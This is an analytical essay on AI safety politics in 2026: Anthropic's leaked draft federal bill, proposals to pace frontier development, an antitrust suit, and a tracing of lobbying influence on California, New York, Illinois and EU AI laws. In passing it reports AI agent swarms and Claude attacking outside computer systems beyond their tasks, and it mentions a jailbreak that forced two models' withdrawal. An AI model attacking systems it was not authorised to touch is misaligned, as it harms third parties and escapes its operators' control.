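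Leicht therefore advised Anthropic to do less advocacy, avoid partisan positioning and keep any political funding from depending too heavily on one lab. He doubted that a "slightly more thoughtful tech company" had much audience beyond perhaps five Democratic senators. He made an exception for a company that cares only about the next few years, which would gain little by rebuilding a reputation for neutrality and might as well advocate openly. The exception is relevant to Anthropic, which expects AI to transform society within very few years.

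Anthropic did the opposite of what Leicht advised. It gave $40 million to a group that supports candidates who want AI regulated, and it lost government business over its dispute with the Pentagon. Leicht had noted that it had not yet suffered such a loss. Even so, in April 2026 the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair passed on its warning about Mythos to the heads of large banks. In June officials rejected its assurance that a flaw in Fable's safeguards was minor. The administration thus trusted the company's warning more than its defence of its own product, as listeners should under the theory of statements against interest. Leicht's spiral may apply more to people who oppose regulation than to officials responsible for handling a specific danger.

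### The leaked bill

Politico published Anthropic's draft federal bill in October 2026. Anthropic said the draft was a legislative version of its Advanced AI Framework, a set of policy proposals the company had promoted since June. Hashim thought the FRONTIER Act was much stronger. The act dated from July, before AI safety became such a prominent issue.

The draft would have required several steps to block even a model above its threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously hurt. An evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would examine the lab and its models. If the evaluator found such a risk, it would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The department would then have to petition a federal court and make its own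 detailed case.

The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft bill made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge might consider that harm anyway.

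Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a post quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangers at work. Mowshowitz replied that the workplace law lets a judge issue a temporary order before the employer hears about the case. He wanted the same for AI, so that the model would be taken down first and the legal argument would follow soon afterwards.

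Amodei defended the courts more fully in December, in a reply to another critic that the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 printed in translation in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026). He argued that a rule that sounds lenient can be strict in practice. An agency that must justify itself to a judge has to collect evidence and reason carefully, he wrote, while one that can block any model it likes never has to develop a rigorous procedure and so may approve dangerous models. He admitted that Anthropic has biases but asked critics not to dismiss his argument because of them, since the company has learned how rules work in practice from training and releasing models.

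Amodei's argument is plausible, and Anthropic had recently experienced the alternative. In June the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models within hours, over a jailbreak that gave attackers little they could not get from other models. The episode shows that unchecked power can be used erratically, but not that it tends to be used leniently. The argument also supports only part of the draft. Congress could require the department to justify itself in court without telling the judge to give the evaluators' findings no deference, and without listing only the downsides of a block.

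Anthropic's critics objected just as strongly to the draft's preemption of state laws. The draft would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, while leaving states free to legislate on child safety and whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same. But Anthropic's draft also aimed to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it even harder to get a court order against a frontier model.

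The Commerce Department would have had no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model, so only Congress could have made the rules stricter. Hashim found this hard to reconcile with Anthropic's forecasts, because Jack Clark had recently said AI might become fully able to improve itself the following year. Congress seldom amends a technical statute that quickly.

Evaluators would have registered by certifying themselves, without a licence. Labs could have paid them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The ban on payment by results would not have prevented this. An evaluator paid a flat $1 million a year would lose nothing under its current contract by writing a critical report, but it could lose $4 million if the lab would otherwise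 have renewed for four more years. The new Illinois law has a similar weakness, because companies there also choose and pay their auditors.

Cimino pointed out that the damage threshold came from California law, though he thought it was probably time to reconsider it. An incident that summer shows why the threshold could be hard to meet. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Amodei acknowledged that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but feared that a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. Under Anthropic's draft, the government might have struggled to show that such a model posed an "imminent" risk of $1 billion in damage until it was already much more dangerous.

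Hashim thought the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on labs' security, models that escape their developers' control and the risks of automating AI research. Mowshowitz also found it stronger in some respects, but he doubted that passing it would be better than passing nothing, because of the state laws it would have removed.

### Why did Anthropic ask for it?

Hashim thought the draft read as if Anthropic's business interests had prevailed over its concern for safety. He also saw it as the company's attempt to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" had singled it out, a motive that has less to do with profit. Amodei blamed poor execution. In his December post he wrote that congressional offices had asked for the framework in legislative form, that he told his team to go ahead, and that he never read the result. He took responsibility for presenting the text as if it were a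 complete bill and for making its preemption too broad.

His account is hard to reconcile with the company's first response in October, when a spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Even a draft that a company considers incomplete can influence legislators once it is shared with them. Mowshowitz objected to this draft as a starting point, because legislators often begin with somebody else's wording and negotiate from there.

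Anthropic's later changes help compare the three explanations. It conceded most on preemption. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company promised within days to revise the draft. Cimino said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. By the end of November, Amodei wanted any federal bill to be "primarily" a floor that states could exceed in most areas. He also said obeying AI laws should not protect companies from lawsuits over the harm they cause.

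Anthropic has changed its position less on blocking, where Cimino and Amodei continued to defend a court procedure. If the October draft was careless, the company's next proposal should also correct the one-sided instruction to judges. But if Anthropic mainly wants protection from the government, it has more reason to keep that instruction than to keep preemption.

The episode also shows that outside critics can influence a lab. Safety advocates got Anthropic to change its position on preemption within weeks, but only because someone leaked the text.

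### Amodei's record of sacrifices

Calvin was not satisfied by Cimino's post and asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes his nine criticisms, four of which concerned the company's growth: an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on accelerating AI research, and the finding that Claude already led 26% of AI development tasks.

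Two others concerned promises. Anthropic had rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. It had also written a weaker compliance framework that placed no binding limits on how it uses models internally. The last three concerned what it told others: the draft bill, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress about Claude's attacks on outside systems. In the letter, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals in the model, but it later backed away from that explanation.

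Amodei replied on 21 October with a list of nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. He mentioned strict safeguards against biological misuse, a refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled firms, support for export controls and state AI laws, and the dispute with the Pentagon. The company had the first Mythos-class models in February but did not make one generally available until June. Amodei wrote that by waiting, the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (Constantin, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, 2026).

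The rest of his list covered an essay on AI policy, the company's detailed safety reports and its gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. In response to Calvin's list, he called the growth ordinary business, defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the other three matters better.

Amodei was right to point to costs, since a company that cared only about profit would avoid them. But he chose the examples, and several have other possible explanations. Export controls also hold back Chinese competitors. Strict biological safeguards reduce the risk of a scandal, although Amodei says competitors use them as a selling point against Anthropic. Mowshowitz doubts that a hidden scheme lay behind any of the nine decisions, but thinks circumstances forced several of them.

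The rewritten scaling policy matters more than most items on either list. Anthropic had gained credibility by promising to stop in certain circumstances, then removed the promise when it wanted more flexibility. Patell and Guest identified this weakness in signals of restraint, that the sender can later change its mind. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but anyone relying on its next voluntary promise has to allow for another revision.

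Financial pressure could affect the company's requests without anyone giving improper orders. A lab that has committed to $500 billion of computing power needs revenue to pay for it, so each month of delay costs more than it did when the company was small. Since November, Anthropic has also had public shareholders. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated mission against profit but does not oblige them to put the mission first. Amodei's requests may therefore tend towards forms of restraint that the business can survive. Those could still be good policies, but they may not be the strictest ones worth having.

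### Proposals to slow down

Staff at the labs had asked for help with slowing down before Amodei did. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies released a joint statement with 1,134 signatures, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) website later listed 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

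The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, because AI companies might soon automate AI research and lose control of the results. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They explained that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Even a sincere promise by one lab would not solve that problem.

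In September Amodei proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Labs would first give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether a lab was keeping its promises. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

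In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei called for a law that would make each lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days. It would also postpone the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026).

Critics thought the waits were too short to matter. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock tested them in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because a lab can continue its research with its previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but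 on these estimates the 60-day wait would add about a third of a year and Anthropic's own 14-day wait about a tenth.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was more scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that a self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level. Even if all research stopped during each 14-day wait, six waits would add only 84 days.

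The AI Futures Project wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that a purely domestic slowdown would not be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

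OpenAI published a different proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Pachocki suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text:

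perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. This training can make a model better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab could obey the limit while its models became more dangerous.

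A waiting period is simpler to describe, but it restricts only how a lab uses a new model. OpenAI's plan would restrict how capable the model may be, so it depends on a reliable measure of capability. Each company may have favoured a rule that suits its own way of working, but outside researchers can test Kaplan's technical objection if labs let them compare perplexity with performance on difficult tasks. It is harder to judge how OpenAI's leaders would treat a binding version of their plan, because Brockman also funds Leading the Future, the super PAC that attacked the sponsor of New York's frontier AI law.

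### The antitrust suit

Labs that talk about slowing down together also risk breaking competition law. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). American law generally lets a company decide alone to slow its releases, but competitors who agree to restrict what they sell can be liable to their customers.

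A lab that wants restraint can slow down alone with little legal risk, but it may lose ground to its competitors. Coordinating with them can protect its position, but the lab may end up in court. In September, Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and he asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work does not need to wait for a waiver.

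A waiver could let companies use safety talks to discuss prices or keep out new competitors. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Congress could avoid much of the problem by requiring every lab to observe the same waiting period, because the labs would then not need to agree on one among themselves.

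The suit also makes it harder to interpret what labs do next, because a lab that stops talking about a joint slowdown may have lost interest or may be following its lawyers' advice. The legal risk is a good reason to avoid a secret agreement with competitors, but it doesn't explain why a lab would refuse to support a public law.

### Which acts were costly signals?

Few of the acts in this dispute would clearly have been too expensive for a lab indifferent to safety to copy.

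| Act | Cost to those responsible | Would a lab indifferent to safety do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back Mythos-class models until June | Sales and part of a technical lead | Unlikely, unless it lacked the computing power to serve everyone |
| Staff statement, July | Little for each person, with over 1,100 others signing | Staff signed as individuals, so it is weak evidence about the companies |
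| Altman's and Musk's words of support, September | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Accepting evaluators with employee-like access | Staff time, and a risk that outsiders find faults | Less likely, because it would have more to hide |
| Draft federal bill, October | Little in lobbying effort, and it would have limited the government's power | Yes |
| 14-day wait, November | Two weeks' use of each new model in capability research | Possibly, to improve its reputation |
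| Six-week training delay, November | Part of a technical lead | Unlikely, unless the training would have been late anyway |
| OpenAI's proposed capability limits, November | Nothing until other labs agree | Yes |

Investors did not appear to see Anthropic's November commitments as a sacrifice. The company's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, a gain of about $130 billion based on the roughly 18 billion shares implied by its stock market listing. Other news may have contributed, and investors may value a reputation for safety. But if a promise raises a company's value, less scrupulous companies also have a reason to make it.

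The evaluators' access is a better signal because a reckless lab has more to lose from it than a careful one. A lab that has hidden a dangerous incident, for example, has good reason to keep METR's staff out of its offices. Anthropic has gone beyond a promise by starting to work with embedded evaluators. The signal will remain strong only if the evaluators can publish what they find and the lab can't send them away when they find something embarrassing. They could also check claims that outsiders now have to take on trust, such as Anthropic's claim that it was ready to begin training its next model in November.

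Amodei offers to wait 14 days but wants the law to require 60 to 90. A lab that sincerely cares about safety might make the same choice, although his critics see the difference as a sign of weak commitment. Suppose a lab that waits 60 days loses 8 units if it waits alone, because competitors overtake it, and 2 if they all wait. If it cares about safety, it also values the benefit at 1 when it waits alone and 5 when everyone does. On balance, it loses 7 by waiting alone and gains 3 from a law that applies to everyone. A lab indifferent to safety loses 8 by waiting alone and 2 under the law. Neither lab would wait 60 days voluntarily, but only the one that cares about safety would want the law to pass.

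How a lab acts while a binding rule is being negotiated therefore reveals more than how much it gives up voluntarily. Amodei has promised that Anthropic will support laws containing the five elements of his November plan: risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a waiting period and limits on pace. He wrote in December that this would soon become clear, 凤凰网科技 reported. The new Congress will give him the chance to keep that promise.

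A lab's public support for a bill is incomplete evidence that it wants restraint, because its lobbyists can ask for a weaker version in private. Federal lobbying reports don't show whether a company supported or opposed a bill. If Anthropic and OpenAI published every draft and amendment they gave to legislators, anyone could compare their private requests with their public statements without waiting for a leak.

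## Whose influence shows in the laws that passed or failed?

Most of what labs ask legislators for stays private, but legislatures publish successive drafts of bills and companies release some of their letters, so outsiders can check which requests ended up in the text. Enough documents are public to test claims about who changed four American state bills on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act.

### How to trace influence on a text

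*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) compares the three main methods political scientists use to measure influence. In process tracing, a researcher uses documents and interviews to follow a request step by step to the final decision. This tends to underestimate influence, because private meetings leave gaps in the record. A second method is to ask lobbyists and observers which groups had influence, but their answers may be strategic. On European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complained that the other side had far more influence. The third method, preference attainment, compares the outcome with what each group wanted. It can detect the effects of secret lobbying, but it tends to overestimate influence, because a group may get what it wanted for reasons unrelated to anything it did.

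For the same reason, a match between a request and a result is weak evidence by itself. It matters how likely the change was without the request. Call that chance p₀, and call the chance with the request p₁. If the request never backfires, the probability that an observed change depended on it is

(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

If legislators grant a lab's odd request that nobody else made, that is better evidence of the lab's influence than if they grant a popular one. To use invented rates, suppose legislators would delete an unpopular clause 80% of the time on their own and 90% of the time if a lab asks. If the lab asks and the clause is deleted, there is only an 11% chance that the lab made the difference. Now suppose the lab asks for an unusual clause, which legislators would add 5% of the time on their own and 40% of the time when asked. If they add it, the chance that the lab made the difference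 is 88%.

Dates can rule out some claims of influence, since a request cannot cause a change that came before it. A group that loses may still have prevented something worse by offsetting the other side's lobbying, so a defeat doesn't prove it had no influence. Counting victories can also mislead, because a company that gets one request in five may have got the one it cared about most. Some groups may get what they want without asking. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) investigates this possibility with a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities.

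A large budget doesn't establish influence either. Dür describes an American project on 98 policy issues, in which a group's finances only weakly predicted its success and businesses did only slightly better than other groups. The best evidence of influence is a draft that changed after a dated request, when few others wanted the same change and an official confirms the connection. Lobbyists like to claim an impact that decision-makers like to deny, so even the official's word needs checking.

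### SB 1047: Anthropic's letter and the veto

California state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow safety plans and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was one of the bill's sponsors, outside groups that promote a bill in the legislature. On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if legislators made all the changes it proposed. Anthropic wanted companies to write their own safety plans, and the state to act mainly when companies were dishonest or after a catastrophe had occurred.

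Wiener's amendments came on 15 August, 23 days later. Nathan Calvin, who then worked for the Action Fund, summarised them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| Anthropic's request in July | The bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Abolished, but an existing agency took over its most important powers |
| Before any harm, penalise only missing or dishonest safety plans and imminent risks | Civil penalties only for harm or imminent risk, though the attorney general could still seek court orders earlier |
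| After a catastrophe, let the quality of a company's plan count in judging whether it took reasonable care | Adopted |
| Drop a rule on uniform prices for computing and AI models | Adopted |
| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Treat a fine-tuned (further trained) model as new only above $10 million, or 10% of the original cost if that is more | A $10 million threshold |
| Drop identity checks on large customers of cloud computing firms | Rejected |
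| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, not 72 hours | Rejected |
| Narrow the protection of whistleblowers | Mostly rejected |

The timing of the amendments is consistent with Anthropic's influence, and Wiener, the bill's author, confirmed much of the connection. "We accepted a number of very reasonable amendments," he said, adding that they addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*).

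The main rival explanation is the influence of those "many others". Calvin attributed the end of the pricing rule to startups as well as larger companies, and presented the fine-tuning threshold as protection for open-source developers. Legislators had also been revising the bill before Anthropic wrote. In June the Assembly's privacy committee was analysing a version "as proposed to be amended". The clause on reasonable care is better evidence of Anthropic's influence than the end of the pricing rule, because Anthropic had called liability after a catastrophe the core of its proposal, and few companies ask for a law that could make them liable for what their customers do.

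Wiener also made changes that Anthropic had not wanted. The amended bill gave the state power to issue binding rules for auditors and enlarged the planned oversight board from five members to nine. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, but was not certain.

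Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September despite Anthropic's lukewarm support, so the changes Anthropic had secured never became law. OpenAI had opposed the bill, arguing that such rules belonged at the federal level. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment.

These opponents got the result they wanted, but it is harder to show that they caused it. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous". The California Chamber of Commerce had made the same argument against the bill. Newsom may have found it convincing, or he may have used it to explain a decision he had made for other reasons. Taken literally, the argument supports covering more models, which few of the bill's opponents wanted. Industry pressure probably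 contributed to the veto, but the public record does not show that any one company or argument decided it.

### SB 53: the working group and the September amendments

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. The group was led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. It published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. Anthropic welcomed the draft's emphasis on transparency and pointed out that many of the recommendations matched what the company already did.

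Three weeks later Wiener expanded SB 53, which had mainly covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, to require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's three sponsors, said the amendments would codify the experts' recommendations. A sponsor benefits from linking its bill to the governor's own experts, but Wiener also told legislators in September that he had "incorporated aspects of that working report", according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

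The working group has a strong claim to influence. Its report came out just before the change. Wiener, the bill's author, said he had used it, and Governor Newsom, who could veto the bill, had commissioned it. Wiener might have proposed publication rules anyway, since SB 1047 had included them, but the report gave him a version that Newsom would find hard to reject.

On 16 July the Assembly's privacy committee went further and added yearly outside audits to the bill, starting in 2030, citing the working group's support for third-party assessment. *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for that hearing, also prints a letter in which a coalition of the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade associations opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it.

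By 5 September Wiener had narrowed the bill, and many of the changes matched the coalition's requests. The new text merged overlapping definitions of danger and let companies use their existing system cards as transparency reports. The attorney general lost the power to redefine which developers the law covered. Wiener also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which went further than the coalition's letter, which had objected only to defining them as employees. The coalition did not get the 60 days it wanted for companies to correct violations, or a more flexible deadline for reporting incidents. The coalition had also objected to singling out large companies, but the new text raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million. One change made the bill broader by lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe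 from more than 100 to more than 50, the figure that Anthropic later used in its draft federal bill.

In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also listed the main changes to the bill under the words "To address opposition concerns". These included cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removing the audits. This is strong evidence that the bill's opponents influenced the text, but not that the same opponent prompted every change. The coalition's July letter cannot have prompted the removal of the audits, because it discussed a version of the bill that did not yet contain them.

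Adam Billen of Encode told the committee that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. Newsom's staff may have wanted some of the cuts whether or not companies asked for them. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that, according to Wiener's spokesperson, Anthropic gave technical help and Wiener held talks with the trade group TechNet. Wiener's staff could not answer questions about who made particular edits. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the legislature withheld records of contacts with Wiener and his staff under a legal exemption.

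Anthropic was not on the committee's list of SB 53 supporters in July but was on it in September, so its public endorsement cannot explain why the bill grew in July. The endorsement may have helped the bill pass by showing legislators that a frontier lab found the duties workable, but the Senate had already approved an earlier version 37–0.

Anthropic's private work may have mattered more than its endorsement. The company spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill, according to California records cited by the San Francisco Public Press. The final law also looks much like the plan in Anthropic's letter of July 2024. Under both, companies write their own safety plans, the state penalises false statements about those plans, companies have 15 days to report most incidents, and only employees get whistleblower protections. The last two provisions had been rejected for SB 1047.

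SB 53 resembles Anthropic's proposal enough to make it plausible that Anthropic shaped the law, although it leaves out the liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had called the core of that proposal. But the trade associations also wanted limits on the whistleblower protections, and the working group also favoured transparency, so there is no way to separate Anthropic's influence from that of others who wanted similar things.

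The working group also influenced only parts of the law. Legislators followed its report on publishing plans and reporting incidents, where labs had already accepted similar duties. The report cautioned against using company size to decide which developers to cover, but the law uses a revenue threshold. The report also emphasised independent evaluation, but legislators dropped the audits that would have let outsiders check the plans. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that Meta called the law "a positive step" after Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Meta risked nothing by praising a law that had already been signed, so its praise is not evidence that the company had shaped the text.

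### The RAISE Act: California's words in New York

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, wanted stricter rules than California's, and AI safety groups supported them. Of 79 letters to legislators, 73 backed the bill.

A New York governor can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill, and can sign it on the condition that the legislature later passes changes. Governor Kathy Hochul has used these "chapter amendments" on roughly one bill in seven, more than any predecessor, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that in December 2025 she proposed replacing the text of the RAISE Act with nearly the exact text of SB 53.

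The San Francisco Public Press found that the sections carried over from California matched the original by about 95%. That is strong evidence of where the text came from, because two legislatures do not write the same long passages by accident. Gounardes told the Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on the Californian model and that the sponsors had failed to persuade the office otherwise.

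The sponsors won some concessions before Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, even if they only reasonably believe that one has occurred. Developers must describe how they "handle" risks, instead of how they "approach" them as in Hochul's version, and a new state office will oversee them. But City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the sponsors lost a ban on releasing unsafe models. They also lost a rule that would have covered companies based on their spending on computing, which could have included developers with little revenue. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

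The deadline shows why counting victories can mislead. The sponsors got the number of hours they wanted, but the new text also adopted California's narrower definition of an incident. Under the original act, a lab would have had to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours even if nobody had yet been harmed. The San Francisco Public Press points out that a theft now counts only if it leads to death or injury. A short deadline is less useful if it usually starts after someone has been harmed.

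It is much less clear who persuaded Hochul to copy California. Alphabet and Meta focused their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). A group backed by Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $100,000 on online ads and texted New Yorkers warnings that the act would destroy jobs. Hochul raised money in San Francisco with help from the investor Ron Conway, a backer of the super PAC Leading the Future, and from Julie Samuels, who runs the industry group Tech:NYC. Gounardes said he and his colleagues "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the talks.

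Hochul also received money from people close to the other side. On 3 October, while the act awaited her decision, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that brought her re-election campaign nearly $250,000 and drew well-known AI experts. Donations alone therefore do not predict which side she would favour.

Hochul had other reasons to copy California. In her approval message, she objected that the original act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). President Trump was preparing an executive order against state AI laws that month, so a text that another large state had already adopted was a safer choice. Tech:NYC (2025) praised the alignment for reducing the number of different rules companies had to follow, which a governor might value without any lobbying.

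The industry's gains in California reached New York because Hochul imported the text that opponents of SB 53 had helped to narrow. No one has proven that advertisements or donations in New York caused her to do so. She signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026 and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026).

### SB 315: audits pass in Illinois

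Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois based much of SB 315 on the California and New York laws. Illinois added compulsory outside audits, so that requirement is the part that needs explaining. The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, and the Senate passed it nearly unanimously.

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the AI safety bill that Illinois lawmakers passed. The rest of the technology lobby fought hard against it, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic claims to have been the first lab to back the bill. OpenAI had earlier supported a different Illinois bill, which would have shielded labs from liability if their models caused catastrophic harm. Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's policy work, later called the company's blanket support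 for that bill an oversight and said it had never favoured the shield.

California dropped its audit clause in 2025 to satisfy opponents, while Illinois kept one in 2026 with two leading labs in favour. This comparison has weaknesses as evidence that the labs' support got the audits through. There is no record of either lab asking California to remove the audits. By mid-2026 Illinois legislators had also seen Mythos and the alarm that followed it, and they could copy a framework that two states had already tested politically. The labs' support probably made it easier to vote for the bill, since opponents could no longer claim to speak for the whole industry, but a near-unanimous legislature might well have passed it without them.

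OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want the rest of the bill. According to MultiState, it calls its strategy "reverse federalism", meaning that states adopt nearly identical laws that together work as a national standard. A lab with that aim might accept audits to get a third matching law, so its support for the bill could be sincere even if it did not want the audits.

Illinois delayed the audits until 2028, but this is poor evidence that lobbying by the trade association CCIA worked. The CCIA objected that there was no established method for such audits and no body of qualified auditors, as Tech Jacks Solutions reports. California's privacy committee had chosen an even later date, 2030, for the same reason when it first proposed audits, so legislators who favoured audits could see for themselves that auditors needed time to prepare.

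Research organisations and advocates can claim some credit for the idea of third-party audits. The California working group recommended third-party assessment in 2025, and advocates had sought audits in California and New York before Illinois took them up. Crediting any of them with the Illinois clause itself would require a draft they supplied or a legislator who named them as an influence.

New York is harder to use as a comparison because accounts differ. NYU Stern's centre writes that the RAISE Act required audits when the legislature passed it, and that negotiators later removed the requirement under heavy industry influence. City & State New York does not list audits among the major losses in the December deal. Until someone uses the drafts to establish when the requirement was removed, it is unsafe to blame Hochul or the companies lobbying her.

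### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no rules specifically for general-purpose models. National governments were already negotiating such rules during 2022, before ChatGPT appeared and made the subject urgent. The European Parliament adopted its own version in June 2023.

OpenAI argued to European officials in 2022 that a general-purpose system should not count as high-risk in itself. The final AI Act does not treat such systems as high-risk by default, which is what OpenAI asked for, but it imposes a separate set of duties on general-purpose models. Google and Microsoft wanted much the same as OpenAI, so OpenAI's lobbying is only one of several possible explanations for the outcome.

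The clearest test came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on these models with codes of conduct. The developers Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had campaigned against binding duties. Three weeks later the negotiators agreed on binding duties anyway, with stricter ones for models that pose a systemic risk. The companies did not get their main demand, but they may still have had some effect, because the Parliament might have obtained stricter rules if three large governments had not resisted.

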